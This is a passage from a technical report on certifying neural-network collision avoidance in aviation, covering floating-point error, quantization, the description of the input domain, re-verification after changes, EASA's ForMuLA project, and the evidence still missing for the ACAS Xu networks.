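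where $u$ is about 0.00000006 in single precision. The bound holds for any order of addition, as long as no number becomes too large or too small for the format. A unit with 50 inputs and an offset has 51 terms, so its error is at most about three millionths of the sum on the right. Later layers can amplify this error, so a tool has to carry it through the network. At the border between two advisories there is no margin, and the requirement has to allow either one.

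### The code on the aircraft

Research tools usually verify a network stored in an exchange format, a file that lists the layers and weights. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) points out that such files don't show the number types and optimizations of the final software. It gives the example of a simple activation function that never decreases in exact arithmetic but sometimes does in 32-bit arithmetic. Engineers could verify the program code instead, but earlier attempts with general software verifiers had mixed results.

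Quantization, which stores weights with fewer digits to save memory and time, changes the network. If it turns a weight of 0.4137 into 0.41, a proof about the original weights no longer applies, so engineers should quantize first and verify afterwards. Quantization can also help with numerical errors. Jia and Rinard recommend quantized networks to avoid floating-point errors, and Szász and colleagues note that fixed-point arithmetic has a bounded rounding error. Whole-number addition also gives the same result in any order unless a number overflows.

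A compiler may reorder additions or merge a multiplication and an addition into one step with a single rounding. Graphics processors split sums among many units and may add the parts in a different order each time. A small avionics network doesn't need such hardware and can run in a fixed order on one processor core. Szász and colleagues prove that interval arithmetic bounds the deployed result of a sum if the tool uses the order that gives the extreme values. That order is easy to identify when only one is possible.

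For networks with few inputs, engineers could also round the inputs and run the flight code on every combination. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) lists rounded inputs among the options for simple systems, and Bak and Tran used them in their backward search. Their coarser grid has about 46,000 intruder positions, 240 headings and 156 pairs of speeds, or roughly 1.7 billion inputs for each network. At 10,000 runs a second, testing them all would take about two days per network. Doing this on the aircraft's own computer would cover arithmetic rounding, compilation and hardware together, and the authority would not have to trust a verifier. The closed-loop analysis would still have to account for the rounded inputs.

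### Describing the domain

A box of input ranges treats the inputs as independent, but real measurements depend on each other. Standard air pressure falls from 1,013 hectopascals at sea level to 188 at 40,000 feet. A box covering these altitude and pressure ranges includes sea-level pressure at 40,000 feet, a combination no aircraft will meet.

A property that holds throughout the box also holds for every real state inside it, so impossible states do not invalidate a proof. But they do produce counterexamples that are irrelevant to certification, and they can make it impossible to prove a property that holds for every real state. Liu's *Practical Formal Verification of Industrial Neural Networks in Aerospace* describes Collins Aerospace's approach, which replaces the box with a convex hull, the smallest shape without dents that contains all the data points. Its sides are flat, so leading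 verifiers can handle it directly.

In the pressure example, the hull fills only about a ninth of the box, but it still contains some impossible states. One of them, halfway between the two extremes, is a pressure of 600 hectopascals at 20,000 feet, where the standard value is 466. For the ring of starting positions that Clavière and colleagues used, a hull is no better than a box, because it also includes the collision at the center. A hull drawn around recorded data can also leave out rare states that do occur. The proof then doesn't cover them, which is more dangerous than using a box that is too large.

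The German Aerospace Center (DLR) starts from the aircraft's use instead of the data. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* separates the operational domain of the whole system from the operational design domain of the learned component. Engineers describe the users and scenarios, list the operating conditions in a table, assign functions to components, and then derive the parameters for the network, each with a range and a distribution. DLR applied this method to a simplified collision avoidance system. EASA asks applicants to trace each parameter back to the system's conditions where possible. A proof needs only the ranges, while a generalization bound also depends on the distributions. Specifying each parameter separately would still miss the dependencies between parameters that Liu's hull partly captures, so an applicant may need both methods.

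Whether a counterexample is a defect also depends on the domain. Cofer reports that Collins used Marabou to check a Boeing collision avoidance network. When both aircraft flew in the same direction less than 2,750 meters apart, the ownship always turned away. But at the minimum distance analyzed, it did not turn away from an oncoming intruder. This is a defect if aircraft can get that close in service. If another system always acts earlier, the state lies outside the domain, but the applicant then has to prove that the other system does so.

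### What to prove again after a change

Retraining invalidates every earlier proof about the network, but other changes affect less of the evidence. The following table follows from what each proof depends on:

| Change | Network properties | Closed-loop proofs | Link to flight code |
|---|---|---|---|
| All networks retrained | Repeat | Repeat | Repeat |
| One of the 45 networks retrained | Repeat for that network | Repeat, because the networks take turns | Repeat for that network |
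| Slower pilot response in the model | Keep | Repeat | Keep |
| New compiler or processor | Keep for the exact network | Keep for the exact network | Repeat |
| Wider range of speeds | Repeat for the added speeds | Repeat | Check the rounding limits again |

A control envelope reduces this work because its proof is about the aircraft's motion and still holds after the network is retrained. If the pilot model changes, engineers have to adjust the envelope and recheck the network against it.

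Airbus found that proof saves the most effort during maintenance, because its software repeats the proofs automatically. The same should be true for the ACAS Xu properties, which the best tools now check in seconds. It is less true for closed-loop proofs, which can take much longer to run, as with the 12-day analysis by Clavière and colleagues. Brat's *Are we ready for the first EASA guidance* quotes an objective from EASA's 2021 draft that called for a safety assessment after any change to a system with a learned component, but did not specify which proofs to repeat.

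### The ForMuLA project

ForMuLA, a joint project of EASA and Collins Aerospace, published its report in April 2023. According to EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA*, formal methods can help applicants meet key objectives for stability, robustness and intended behavior in the agency's guidance. Combined with statistics, they can also help check data quality. In slides, Cofer calls formal methods an "anticipated means of compliance", which is a weaker status than an accepted one.

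The project's worked example was a network that estimates how much longer a mechanical bearing in airborne equipment will last. Ground crews use the estimate to plan maintenance. The team checked stability and robustness, and also that the estimate moves in the expected direction when an input changes.

The project report recommends no particular tool, and EASA's summary says the tools need to scale better and apply more widely. Scale is no longer a problem for the bearing network. VNN-COMP includes 62 problems based on it, and in 2026 seven tools solved them all, proving 45 and finding counterexamples to 17. But the network's estimate doesn't steer anything, so the case has no feedback loop and doesn't show how a property of a network could be used to establish that a flight path is safe.

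The results went into EASA's larger MLEAP project, which used drone collision avoidance as one of three test cases and published its final report in May 2024. Cofer argues that such evidence could support even level A for networks with a few well-defined numerical inputs, though not for networks that process images. However, EASA's initial policy and the draft joint standard both exclude levels A and B.

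### The evidence for one collision avoidance system

Suppose a manufacturer wanted to install the public ACAS Xu networks in a large drone. The source of each requirement is in parentheses. "Inference" marks a requirement that follows from the gaps described above rather than from a rule or draft.

| Claim | Evidence available today | What is missing | Who could supply it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each stated property holds (DO-333; tool approval under DO-178C and DO-330) | Three tools settled all 186 benchmark problems | A qualified verifier, or certificates and a qualified checker | Tool developers and an avionics company |
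| The properties describe the whole function (DO-333) | Ten properties, plus a table with an advisory for every grid point | Requirements between grid points and for sequences of advisories | The committee behind the ACAS Xu standard |
| The proofs cover every input in service (DO-333; EASA guidance) | Ranges for the five inputs, and DLR's method for describing the domain | Sensor errors, dependencies between inputs, and a monitor for inputs outside the domain | The manufacturer, with traffic data from the FAA and EUROCONTROL |
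| The flight code gives the proved advisories (DO-333; draft joint standard) | Proofs about the exact network | A proved rounding margin, or a run of the flight code on every rounded input | The avionics company |
| The advisories prevent every avoidable collision in the model (inference) | Proofs for ten encounters, but known collisions in others | A corrected network, then a proof that allows for turning intruders and late pilots | Network designers and research groups |
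| The remaining risk is acceptable (existing safety rules) | Simulations in which similar networks did about as well as the table | How often flights leave the proved conditions, and how often a collision follows | Air traffic organizations and drone operators |
| The evidence is still valid after a change (EASA's 2021 draft for the safety assessment; inference for the proofs) | Automatic checks of network properties within seconds | An agreed list of proofs to repeat | The applicant, in agreement with the authority |
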